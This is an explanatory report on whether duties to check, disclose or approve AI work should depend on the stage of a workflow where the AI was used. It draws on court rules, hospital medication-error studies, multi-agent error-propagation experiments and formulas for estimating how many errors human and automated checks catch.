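# Should oversight duties depend on which stage of a workflow an AI touched?

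## What it means to tie oversight to a stage of work

Rules about artificial intelligence (AI) at work often apply to one step of a job rather than the whole job. Such a rule requires a person to check, disclose or approve an AI system's output if the system drafted a document or made a decision, but lets people use the same system freely for formatting, research or summarizing. Courts, hospitals, scientific journals, software firms and legislatures all have to decide which steps to cover. The decision is hard because a mistake that an AI system makes at an early step can end up in a passage that a person later writes unaided.

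A legal brief, for example, is the written argument that a lawyer files with a court. Someone researches the law, summarizes the cases, drafts the argument and polishes the prose, and then a lawyer signs and files the brief. AI tools can help at every step except the signature. Tying oversight to a stage of work means deciding at which of these steps using AI should oblige somebody to check. Hardly anyone would require a check for spell-checking or let a machine-written argument go to a judge unread, but research is less clear. In the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper on the civil courts of England and Wales, the working group set aside spelling, transcription and formatting tools as "administrative uses". Its members disagreed about legal research software, whose results may end up in the argument.

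### Duties and triggers

A *stage* is a distinct step in a piece of work, such as research, summarizing, drafting, editing, deciding or acting. An *oversight duty* is a person's obligation to check, disclose, approve or record AI work, or to avoid using AI. The *trigger* is the fact that makes the duty apply.

A duty to check requires someone to compare the AI's work with something reliable, such as the judgment that a brief cites. A duty to disclose requires telling the reader that AI took part, as the federal court for northern Texas requires on the first page of a brief; the reader must then decide what to do about it. A duty to record requires keeping a *provenance record*, an account of what the AI did, at which stage, and who reviewed it. Keeping this record doesn't by itself catch errors, but it lets someone trace them afterwards. A duty to abstain bars the use of AI in that step,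 as when the Supreme Court of New South Wales requires a witness statement to declare that AI did not generate its content.

People easily mistake approval for checking. To approve work is to give consent without which it cannot go forward. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate. They contrast it with a switch, which lets a person stop or change what a system does, but the system keeps running if that person does nothing. A signature on a brief is a gate, even if the signer has read little of the brief.

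Researchers tend to use the word "oversight" more narrowly than rule-writers do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and judges it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. Disclosure or record-keeping alone would fall short. The paper also warns of an illusion of control, which arises when an organization makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A junior lawyer who has to approve forty AI summaries in a morning is in roughly that position. The European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. Many of the Act's duties for these systems have been postponed until December 2, 2027.

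Two rules can impose the same duty but cover very different work because their triggers differ. A *stage-based rule* applies when someone used AI at a particular stage. For example, if a machine drafted the brief, a lawyer must verify it. An *output-based rule* requires a check of the finished product, whichever stage AI touched. The Civil Justice Council's approach to lawyers' own documents comes close to an output-based rule, since a named lawyer answers for the whole document and nobody has to declare AI use. The council kept this position in its final report of October 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

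Other rules depend on the effect on a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux point out that in the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though the score only prepares the bank's decision. A rule based on effect can therefore cover an earlier stage that a stage-based rule would probably exempt.

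A rule can also combine a stage of work with other triggers. Legal Futures reported in *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) that the council's final report recommends that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, and that the working group stressed that it cared about the result of using AI rather than the use or the tool. This recommendation is wider than a rule about drafting, because an AI-made chronology that a witness read before giving an account might also count as influence.

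### The four-stage model and where it fits badly

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and acting on the decision. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A legal research product, for example, might search on its own but leave every choice of argument to the lawyer. The level of automation matters as well as the stage. Baum and Laux describe the move from the scale's fifth level to its sixth as a change from a gate to a switch. At the fifth level, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, while at the sixth it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in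 time.

The steps of a brief map onto the four stages only roughly.

| Step | Nearest stage | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Acquiring information | A search tool ranks its results, and ranking is already analysis |
| Summarizing | Analyzing information | Leaving something out is a choice, and the reader cannot see it |
| Drafting | Analysis and decision together | The writer picks arguments while wording them |
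| Polishing | None | Changing "may" to "must" changes the claim |
| Deciding what to argue, and signing | Selecting a decision | The signer may know the cases only from a summary |
| Filing | Acting | Little; the step is easy to see and hard to undo |

Drafting is the hardest stage to tie oversight to, because it includes work from other stages. To write one paragraph of argument, a lawyer recalls the cases, works out what they establish, chooses a line of argument and puts it into words, usually several times over. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) use the example of writing the first sentence of a scientific article. They treat the writer, human or machine, as a control loop that takes in information, compares it with a goal and produces words. Each part of the loop can contain further loops. An AI writing assistant may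 search online for material, generate samples to find out what tone the user wants, and double-check a word when its confidence is low. If it searches, someone who opened the tool to draft has also used it for research. That is true even if the model, which Schrills and Franke present as a framework that still needs testing, turns out to be wrong.

How finely to divide the work into stages is also a choice. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route, which makes the driver a gate for lane changes and a switch for route selection. If a court treats "preparing the brief" as a single stage, the lawyer's signature governs all of it. If it divides the same work into six stages, a machine may have completed several of them before anyone had to consent.

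Automation researchers have argued about the model for years. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017) answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The four stages give rule writers a good vocabulary for asking what a machine did, but no grounds for assuming that the early stages are the safe ones.

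### Reasons for tying duties to a stage

The first advantage of tying oversight to a stage of work is that it keeps duties in proportion to risk. If lawyers had to declare every use of AI to correct punctuation, the declarations that mattered would be hard to find among the rest. The Civil Justice Council feared that even declarations about more serious uses would prompt further questions to the court and add to delays. Exempting low-risk stages also leaves reviewers more time for the work that needs it.

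Supporters also want people to keep making the judgments. They would let a machine do *preparatory tasks*, meaning work that feeds into a later judgment, as long as a person makes that judgment. The weakness of this view is that preparation can shape what the person thinks. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form their own view and then combine it with a machine's, and people who think through the machine, so that their judgment could not have had the same content without it. A lawyer who reads the cases and then consults an AI summary is in the first group, while one who reads only the summary is closer to the second, even though the same person signs the same brief either way.

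Stage-based rules are also easy to state, as in "Do not use AI to write witness evidence", and people already sort their work in roughly this way. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), which catalogues how professionals use AI, describes a person reviewing the output when AI drafts legal correspondence, insurance authorizations or radiology reports. Its entry on summarizing describes decision-makers who want a general understanding of an unfamiliar topic and treat the model as a brainstorming tool. This is some evidence that the categories come naturally, though it does not show that the habit is safe. The rules can also be hard to apply. The Civil Justice Council conceded that the line between unobjectionable help and generating text falls in different places for different kinds of document.

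### Three conditions for better accuracy

A stage-based rule reliably improves accuracy only under three conditions. Most errors must enter at the stages the rule covers, someone must later catch errors from exempt stages, and people must be able to tell which stages AI touched.

How many errors a stage-based rule removes depends on where the errors arise and how often lawyers recognize AI drafting, as some invented figures show. Suppose a batch of briefs would contain twenty errors, sixteen from drafting and four from research, and the rule requires a check of AI drafting that catches three quarters of the drafting errors and none of the research errors. The check removes twelve errors and leaves eight. If sixteen errors came from research and four from drafting, the same check would remove three and leave seventeen. With the original split, if lawyers recognized AI drafting only half the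 time, the check would remove six and leave fourteen.

The *entry point* of an error is the stage at which it enters the work, and it is easy to misidentify. If a draft cites a fictitious case, the drafting tool may have invented it, or a research tool may have supplied it earlier. Whoever finds it in the draft will tend to blame the drafting. A rule-writer who counts errors where people notice them, rather than where they began, will put the oversight duty on the wrong stage.

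The second condition concerns *propagation*, in which an error carries into later stages, often in a changed form. Schrills and Franke observe that incomplete, stale or distorted input degrades every later stage. For example, a misread judgment becomes a wrong sentence in a summary, then a premise stated with confidence in the argument. A *boundary check*, made when work passes from one stage to the next, or an *end check* of the finished product might stop the error. How well either check works depends on its *catch rate*, the share of the errors present that it finds.

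A check at the end of a workflow can easily miss invented sources. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a reference to a real paper and a reference to an invented one can look identical on the page, so a checker has to search the literature to tell them apart. They cite an estimate that roughly one in every 277 biomedical papers in the first part of 2026 contained a reference to a nonexistent work. That figure leaves out the fakes that authors or editors caught, so it gives no catch rate, but it does show that later stages cannot be relied on to catch fake references introduced during research.

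An *error of omission*, where something that should be there is missing, is even harder for an end check to catch. If an AI summary drops the passage in a judgment that hurts the client's case, the finished brief still reads well. The person best placed to notice is whoever compares the summary with the judgment at the boundary between the two stages, but an exemption for summarizing removes the obligation to make that comparison. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes people less likely to make it voluntarily.

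A stage-based rule also depends on knowing where AI was used. The Civil Justice Council expects that it may soon be difficult to tell when and how lawyers have used AI, as software makers build it into ordinary legal tools. When work is divided, the partner who signs may not know that a trainee's research memo began as a chatbot's answer. A provenance record can help if people keep it as they work, but this takes effort at every stage, including the exempt ones, and so cancels part of the reduction in work that made the rule attractive.

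A rule that doesn't meet these conditions may still catch some errors, which would make it better than no rule. It could also make matters worse if people take the exemption as a sign that research needs no checking, or move work into an exempt stage to avoid the duty.

Some rules have aims other than accuracy. The Civil Justice Council wants AI kept out of the substance of trial witness statements because the evidence should be in the witness's own words, and its proposed declaration covered even "rephrasing" what the witness said. A statement polished by AI could be entirely true and still break such a rule. Error rates and catch rates therefore matter little in judging whether the rule is a good one, though it too depends on people being able to tell where AI was used.

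## Finding where errors enter and how far they travel

To decide which stages of a job need a check, a rule-writer needs to know how many errors enter at each stage and how many of those someone catches later. Investigators can find out by tracing past incidents back to the stage where they began, planting known errors in a workflow and following them, or searching the logs of AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps) for the step that made a run fail.

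### Tracing incidents back to a stage

The best model for this kind of measurement is *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995), a six-month study of medication errors in 11 units of two Boston hospitals. It covered all four stages by which a drug reaches a hospital patient: a physician orders it, someone transcribes the order onto a medication sheet, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse administers it.

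Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about possible mistakes and read every patient's record. When they found a likely error, someone from the same profession as the people involved promised them confidentiality and interviewed them before they forgot the details. Two physicians independently judged whether the incident had injured the patient or could have done so. A group of physicians, nurses, pharmacists and systems analysts then assigned each event to one or more of the four stages and looked for its cause. They found 334 errors behind 264 events.

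| Stage | Errors | Share of all errors | Intercepted | Not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 39% | 63 (48%) | 67 |
| Transcription | 40 | 12% | 13 (33%) | 27 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 11% | 13 (34%) | 25 |
| Administration | 126 | 38% | 2 (2%) | 124 |

Ordering and administration produced about the same number of errors, but half of the errors that nobody intercepted arose at administration. The nurse at the bedside is the last person to handle the drug, so nobody is left to notice a mistake. Even for the same type of mistake, a wrong dose, staff intercepted 35 of the 50 that physicians ordered but only 2 of the 34 that arose at administration. Nurses made 86% of all interceptions.

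A rule-writer who looked only at where errors enter would put slightly more effort into ordering than into administration, but would worry most about administration if they looked at which errors get through. Ranking the stages by harm gives a third result. *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995), a companion paper on the same patients, reported that 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries arose at ordering, 34% at administration, 6% at transcription and 4% at dispensing. It recommended prevention at both ordering and administration.

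The two papers don't quite agree, probably because Leape and colleagues counted a missed check as a separate error. If a physician ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they recorded one error at ordering, another at dispensing and a third at administration, because the pharmacist and the nurse could both have stopped it. For the same preventable injuries, they counted 41 errors at ordering and 40 at administration. A US government table that draws on both papers, *Percent of medication errors occurring within the four stages*, therefore gives ranges of 39–49% for ordering and 26–38% for administration. Counting missed checks is reasonable in a safety study, but it obscures where the error entered. A law firm deciding where to place an oversight duty should record where each error first appeared and, in a separate column, which checks it then passed.

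Tracing also depends on somebody noticing the error, so an error of omission that nobody notices can't be traced. Leape and colleagues assumed they had missed some errors, and thought the true interception rate might be considerably higher than their figures. A nurse who questions a wrong dose by telephone, and gets the physician to change it before writing anything down, leaves no record. Collections of court cases about invented citations have the same weakness, since they include only what a judge or an opponent noticed.

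The percentages also vary between workplaces. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* attributes 60% of 492 errors to transcription and only 2% to administration. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* reports that on children's wards in an Ethiopian hospital, ordering produced 46% of the errors, close to the Boston figure, but staff intercepted 20 of those 235 errors, or 8.5%, compared with 48% in Boston. Different search methods may explain some of that gap. Even so, two hospitals where errors enter at similar stages can catch very different shares of them, so a rule that suits one may fail in the other.

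Knowing the stage at which an error occurred does not explain why it occurred, either. In Boston, lack of knowledge about the drug caused 47 of the ordering errors and 19 of the administration errors. A second signature at either stage would have done little to supply that knowledge. Leape and colleagues suggested showing physicians a recommended dose as they write the order, which prevents the error instead of catching it afterward.

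An office that uses AI can trace errors in much the same way. hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate complex multi-step workflows?* (2025), a guide for software developers, recommends logging the whole workflow, including human approvals, and tabulating failures by the last stage that succeeded and the first that failed. After fifty faulty briefs, the table would show whether errors usually start between research and summary or between summary and draft. This works only if someone can judge the product of each stage separately, so the office has to keep the research notes as well as the brief.

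### Planting errors and following them

An investigator can trace errors through a workflow by planting them. The investigator takes work with established correct answers, changes some facts at one stage, runs the remaining stages, and looks for the changed facts in all the later output. Because the investigator planted the errors, they know exactly how many there are, including those nobody would otherwise have noticed.

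*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces errors through a chain of four AI agents that write financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst agent computes changes and ratios, a writer agent turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer agent checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer agent has no access to the filings. Singh and Pawar drew on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert-annotated answers, and used the 140 whose answers contained numbers they could alter. They planted 346 wrong numbers immediately after the research stage, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

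They illustrate the effect with a false figure for Boeing. The researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent computes an 8.3% rise from the false number, the writer agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer agent approves the result. To find the error, a reader would then have to trace the remark about supply chains back to a single line in a filing.

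The first experiment had no boundary checks. Singh and Pawar applied two detectors to the output of every stage. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which audited the output without the correct answers. It flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after research, 60.4% after analysis, 53.2% after writing and 50.9% after review. The other was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values, and its detection rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the finished reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both detectors. Detection fell most when the analyst agent turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer agent changed little, and detection rates hardly changed at that stage.

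A second experiment tested other models as auditors at the research stage, where errors are easiest to find. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, flagged 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5, flagged 87.0%. All of them did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a large jump in a percentage often looks absurd. A wrong cost figure can look ordinary, and without the filing even a very good auditor can't tell that it is false.

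The third experiment compared check placements in a new chain built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The finished reports still contained 60.7% of the planted errors with no check, 58.4% with a single check at the end, and 16.2% with a boundary check at each of the three handovers. The paper's percentages come from different experiments and measure different things, so they are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures |
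|---|---|
| 72.0% falling to 50.9% | Share of planted errors that GPT-4o flagged without the answers, after the first and last stages |
| 23.7% | Share that both detectors missed in the finished reports, in a chain without boundary checks |
| 60.7%, 58.4%, 16.2% | Share still present in the finished reports with no check, an end check, and three boundary checks |
| 24.6%, 48.3%, 89.3% | Share that the first, second and third boundary checks each failed to flag |
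| 10.6% | The product of those three shares, which is the predicted survival rate if the checks miss errors independently |

The predicted 10.6% should therefore be compared with the measured 16.2%, since the 23.7% comes from another experiment. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to numbers that changed format along the way, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". Their counts point to a broader problem, which is that the three boundary checks mostly missed the same errors because they all ran the same program against the same reference values. The first check flagged 261 errors, or 75.4%. The second and third added only about five, which raised the total to 76.9% and left 80 errors undetected. If the checks had missed errors independently, together they would have flagged 89.4%.

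The 89.3% figure also makes a late check look less useful than it is. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that nearly nine-tenths of errors are beyond recovery by the last boundary, but they divided by all 346 planted errors, and only about 85 of those remained in the text by then. The third check flagged about 37. If those were among the 85, it found more than two-fifths of the errors still there to find. The first check found over three-quarters on the same basis, so checking early still looks better.

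Dividing by all the planted errors probably also exaggerates the fall in GPT-4o's catch rate from 72.0% to 50.9%, perhaps by a lot. A detector cannot flag an error that a later agent has dropped from the text, and in the third experiment nearly 40% of the errors disappeared without any check.

The boundary checks and the end check differed in more than timing. The boundary checks passed corrections on to the next agent, while the end check could only flag errors because no agent remained to repair the report. It was therefore almost certain to leave as many errors in place as no check at all. A lawyer who finds a false citation the night before filing, however, can still remove it. The experiment gives good evidence for correcting a fact before other work builds on it, but it doesn't show that a final reading is useless when there is time for corrections.

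Correction also caused problems. In 87 of the 266 cases that the boundary checks caught, the next agent removed the false number without adding the right one, which replaced a false statement with an error of omission. Scores for internal consistency fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was much larger: the share of reports free of planted errors rose from 20.0% with the end check to 68.6% with the boundary checks.

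Several features of the study limit how far a rule-writer can rely on it. Singh and Pawar inserted every error after the research stage, so their results don't measure how many errors research itself produces or cover errors that begin in drafting. They tested only one straight chain and only numbers with definite answers, and a misread judgment is harder to score than a misstated cost. The boundary checks were given the correct values, which a human reviewer would first have to look up. The main chain ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may find more errors but also make subtler ones.

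### When later stages remove errors

Other experiments have found that errors shrink along the chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more unsupported content. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

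What happened to individual claims helps explain why both numbers fell. When one agent passed claims to the next, the later agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, deleted 11.4%, left 21.3% as false as before, and made 7.3% worse. In another 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from agents saying less.

Another part of the drop came from the choice of model. The final score in the three-agent chains equals Llama's average score to six decimal places, so the third agent was evidently always Llama, which had the lowest scores of the three models. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. These scores are still below 0.422, so later agents seem to have removed unsupported claims, but the reduction was smaller than the headline figure.

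Each agent in *Hallucination Cascade* received the original request and all the earlier answers, whereas each agent in *The Hallucination Snowball* received only the latest text. *Cascade*'s topics were also ones on which a model can recognize a mistake from its general training, which it can't do with a cost figure from one company's accounts. Because the designs differ in both respects, comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more. Jamshidi and colleagues do report that a single agent with retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, better than their three-agent chain.

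Hospital nurses fit this pattern too, catching nearly half of the physicians' ordering errors partly because they could look at the order, the chart and the patient. A partner who receives an associate's draft along with the research notes and the judgments is in a similar position. A partner who receives only a polished draft is closer to the reviewer agent that had no filings, and can check little more than whether the argument is coherent. An exemption for research is therefore less dangerous when the partner also receives the notes and judgments.

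### Finding the failing step in an agent's log

AI agents usually leave a complete log, so investigators don't need to interview anyone. To trace a natural failure, researchers collect runs that ended in a wrong result, read each log, and mark the earliest step whose error caused the failure. They call this failure attribution. Because reading long logs is slow, they also have AI models identify the step, then check the models' answers against human labels. Two datasets from 2025 started this line of work. MAST sorted whole runs by type of failure, and Who&When marked one failing step in each of 184 logs.

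More recent models are still unreliable at tracing a failure to its source. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, on Who&When. The models named the exact step in 43–52% of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of the long ones, which average 29. They named the right agent more often, in 57–82% of cases. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also identified agents more accurately than steps. A rule-writer needs to know only the stage, so the agent figures are the relevant ones where each agent handles one stage.

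Better methods may raise both. Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activity of small open models and found that it contained more information about the failing step than the models' answers did. For one model, a simple statistical method applied to that activity identified the failing step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model directly.

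An error can also persist through many later steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 natural failures with an average length of 156 steps. The decisive error typically came 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly price of a room for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. The best method tested found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 24.1% of runs.

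People also find the task hard. When two annotators for *LongRCA Bench* labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and blamed the same role in the workflow 66.1% of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Zhang and colleagues had experts settle the disagreements because they held that each failure has one earliest decisive error.

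*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes that view. Three experts labeled 289 logs for the study and disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code, so they blame different steps. The paper argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that tests accepting only one make models look worse than they are.

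Both sides have some evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) covers 486 failed runs. On one set of tasks averaging 29 steps, agreement between annotators scored 0.91, where 1 is complete agreement. On coding tasks averaging 120 steps, it dropped to 0.67. How much judging a failure is a matter of opinion seems to depend on the work. An office that tallies its own errors could have two people independently assign each error to a stage and treat their disagreement as the margin of error on each count.

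In *TRAJDEBUG*, about 60% of the critical errors arose while the agent was reasoning, often because it misread information it had already gathered. This is the analysis stage in the four-stage model of automation, so a rule that covers only decisions and actions would not cover it. These were software agents on test tasks, so the share may well differ in a law office.

Planted errors seem to be easier to trace than natural ones. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, contains 12,326 artificial failures averaging 7.5 steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which tests an attribution method, leaves out the dataset's single-agent part because methods already score close to the maximum on it. The dataset's logs are also much shorter than natural ones, so length may explain part of the difference. The difference is still a reason for caution about any catch rate based only on planted errors.

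Studies of logs, like studies of hospital incidents, cover only cases that researchers already know went wrong. A report that passes its test despite a serious omission never enters the sample. Logs also record only what happens inside the software, so if a lawyer copies an agent's summary into a brief, the log won't show what happened to it there.

### Calculating how many errors survive

Counts of entering errors and catch rates can go into one formula:

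**surviving errors = Σᵢ eᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − dᵢⱼ)**

In the formula, eᵢ is the number of errors that enter at stage i, and dᵢⱼ is the share of those errors that check j catches. Π multiplies the shares that get past each check after stage i, and Σ adds the results for all the stages. If one check catches 75% of research errors and a later one catches 30%, then 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5%, survive both.

The Boston figures are a simple case because each interception rate already combines all the later checks. Of the 130 ordering errors, 67 (52%) got past those checks. Adding the 27, 25 and 124 uncaught errors from the other stages gives 243 of the original 334.

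An invented example shows how to use the formula to compare possible rules. Suppose every 100 documents contain 12 errors, of which 6 enter at research, 2 at summarizing, 3 at drafting and 1 at the decision. An end check catches 30% of research errors, 40% of summary errors, 60% of drafting errors and 80% of decision errors. A boundary check on research catches 75% of research errors and nothing else. A check on decisions alone catches 80% of decision errors.

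| Stage where errors enter | Errors entering | Left by end check | Left by research check | Left by both | Left by decision check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 6 |
| Summary | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Drafting | 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Decision | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **6.8** | **7.5** | **3.65** | **11.2** |

The decision check performs worst. It removes 80% of the errors that arise at the decision stage, but few arise there, so 11.2 of the 12 remain. A rule that requires human approval of AI decisions and exempts all preparation would have the same effect if the approver looked only at the decision. The end check and the research check work well together because each catches errors that the other tends to miss.

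The ranking of the two better checks depends on the inputs. Used alone, the end check leaves 6.8 errors and the research check leaves 7.5. If 8 research errors entered instead of 6, the end check would leave 8.2 and the research check 8.0. A miscount of two errors in a hundred documents is enough to reverse the ranking, and misidentifying where a few errors entered could easily cause such a miscount.

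The figure of 3.65 for both checks also assumes that the end check is as good at finding research errors that the research check missed as it is at finding other research errors. That is often untrue. If the end check catches only research errors that the research check would also have caught, 1.5 of them survive instead of 1.05, and the total rises to 4.1. The difference is small here because this end check finds few research errors, but it can be large with strong checks. In the experiment by Singh and Pawar, the formula predicts that 10.6% of the errors would get past all three boundary checks, but 23.1% did.

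Checks tend to miss the same errors when they rely on the same information. At one of the Boston hospitals, staff were supposed to check for drug allergies at every stage, but the pharmacists knew of an allergy only if someone had written it on the order. About a third of the orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic were not caught. Two lawyers who read the same AI summary of a judgment, but not the judgment itself, are in the same position, and automation bias may lead both to trust the summary. A second check adds more if the reviewer starts from the source. To get the arithmetic right, an office can test the second check on just the errors that the first one missed and use that rate in the formula.

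A check reduces errors only if someone corrects what it finds. Suppose the research check finds 75% of research errors but the drafter fixes only 80% of those. The effective rate is 60%, and the research check alone leaves 8.4 errors instead of 7.5. Corrections can also introduce new errors, as happened with the spoiled claims in *Hallucination Cascade*. Those belong in the formula as errors entering at the stage where someone makes the correction.

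The formula weights every error equally, though a fictitious case does far more damage than a wrong page number. A rule-writer can correct for this by multiplying each eᵢ by the estimated harm of an average error from that stage. If a decision error does ten times the harm of any other, the 12 errors in the example cause 21 units of harm. The decision check removes 8 of those units, the end check 12.4 and the research check 4.5, so checking the decision now prevents more harm than checking research.

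Few offices will have exact values for these numbers. They can trace a sample of their own faulty documents to estimate where errors enter, plant a few dozen errors in practice files to estimate catch rates, and run the formula with a low and a high value for each number. If the same rule ranks first every time, more measurement won't change the choice. If the order changes, as it did with two extra research errors, the number that changed it is the one to measure next.

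## Measuring what human reviewers catch

The formula for how many errors survive requires a catch rate for every check, and that rate is hard to know when the check is a person reading. A signature on a brief shows that someone approved it, but not how many errors that person would have found. An office can measure the catch rate by planting errors in the work it gives its reviewers.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

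The tester mixes documents containing planted errors with sound ones and gives reviewers the whole batch without saying which are which. Reviewers should have their usual time, tools and access to sources, so that the test resembles the office's real check. The tester then counts the errors reviewers caught, the errors they missed, and the correct passages they wrongly changed.

An invented example shows why wrong changes matter. Suppose 40 of 200 summaries contain a planted error. One reviewer flags 30 of the 40 and 8 of the 160 sound summaries. Another flags 36 of the 40 but also 80 of the sound ones. The second reviewer catches more of the errors, 90% against 75%, but sends half of the sound summaries back for correction, and some of them will return worse.

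*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) uses a similar pair of rates to measure whether lawyers rely on AI appropriately: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how easily a reviewer would detect them.

How often reviewers agree with the AI is a poor substitute for either rate, because a reviewer who approves everything agrees every time. Campagner (2026) found agreement of up to 81% among clinicians whose reliance on the AI was not equally appropriate. To learn whether review is worth having, an office also needs to compare how the person and the AI perform separately. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) provides a statistical method for this comparison.

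A few dozen planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. An estimate this rough can distinguish a good check from a poor one but can't show which of two decent checks is better.

Obvious test errors make reviewers look better than they are, so the tester should copy the kinds of error found in the office's past work, and should delete material as well as alter it. Most documents in the batch should be correct, because if half contain errors, reviewers soon come to expect them and probably search harder than usual.

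### Whether the decision is the right place for a line

The best experimental support for placing oversight duties at the decision stage comes from research on automation in fields such as aviation and process control. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this pattern, the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails.

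A 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by how much was automated and correlated the ranks with performance. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance after the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). In the six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analyzed information with systems that also selected an action, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine chooses actions for them, probably because making the choice keeps a person aware of the situation.

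A rule-writer could reasonably cite this result to justify exempting research and summarizing while covering decisions, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the six experiments reported how people performed after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from those two. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students. The breakdowns also differ from the failures a reviewer of AI work usually faces. In the experiments, the machine stopped and someone had to do the job by hand, whereas a legal AI tool that misreads a judgment keeps running and produces a plausible paragraph. The finding is therefore better evidence of whether people can take over than of whether they notice a mistake.

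Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the pattern on licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with varying amounts of automated support. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advise caution in applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

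Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study was not a proper test. In the study, a valve failed to close while the software supporting the crews kept working normally. Software that helps people manage faults may well help them manage a stuck valve. The study also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. It measured awareness by asking which readings mattered, not what they were. The crews' own ratings of feeling out of the loop did follow the predicted trend.

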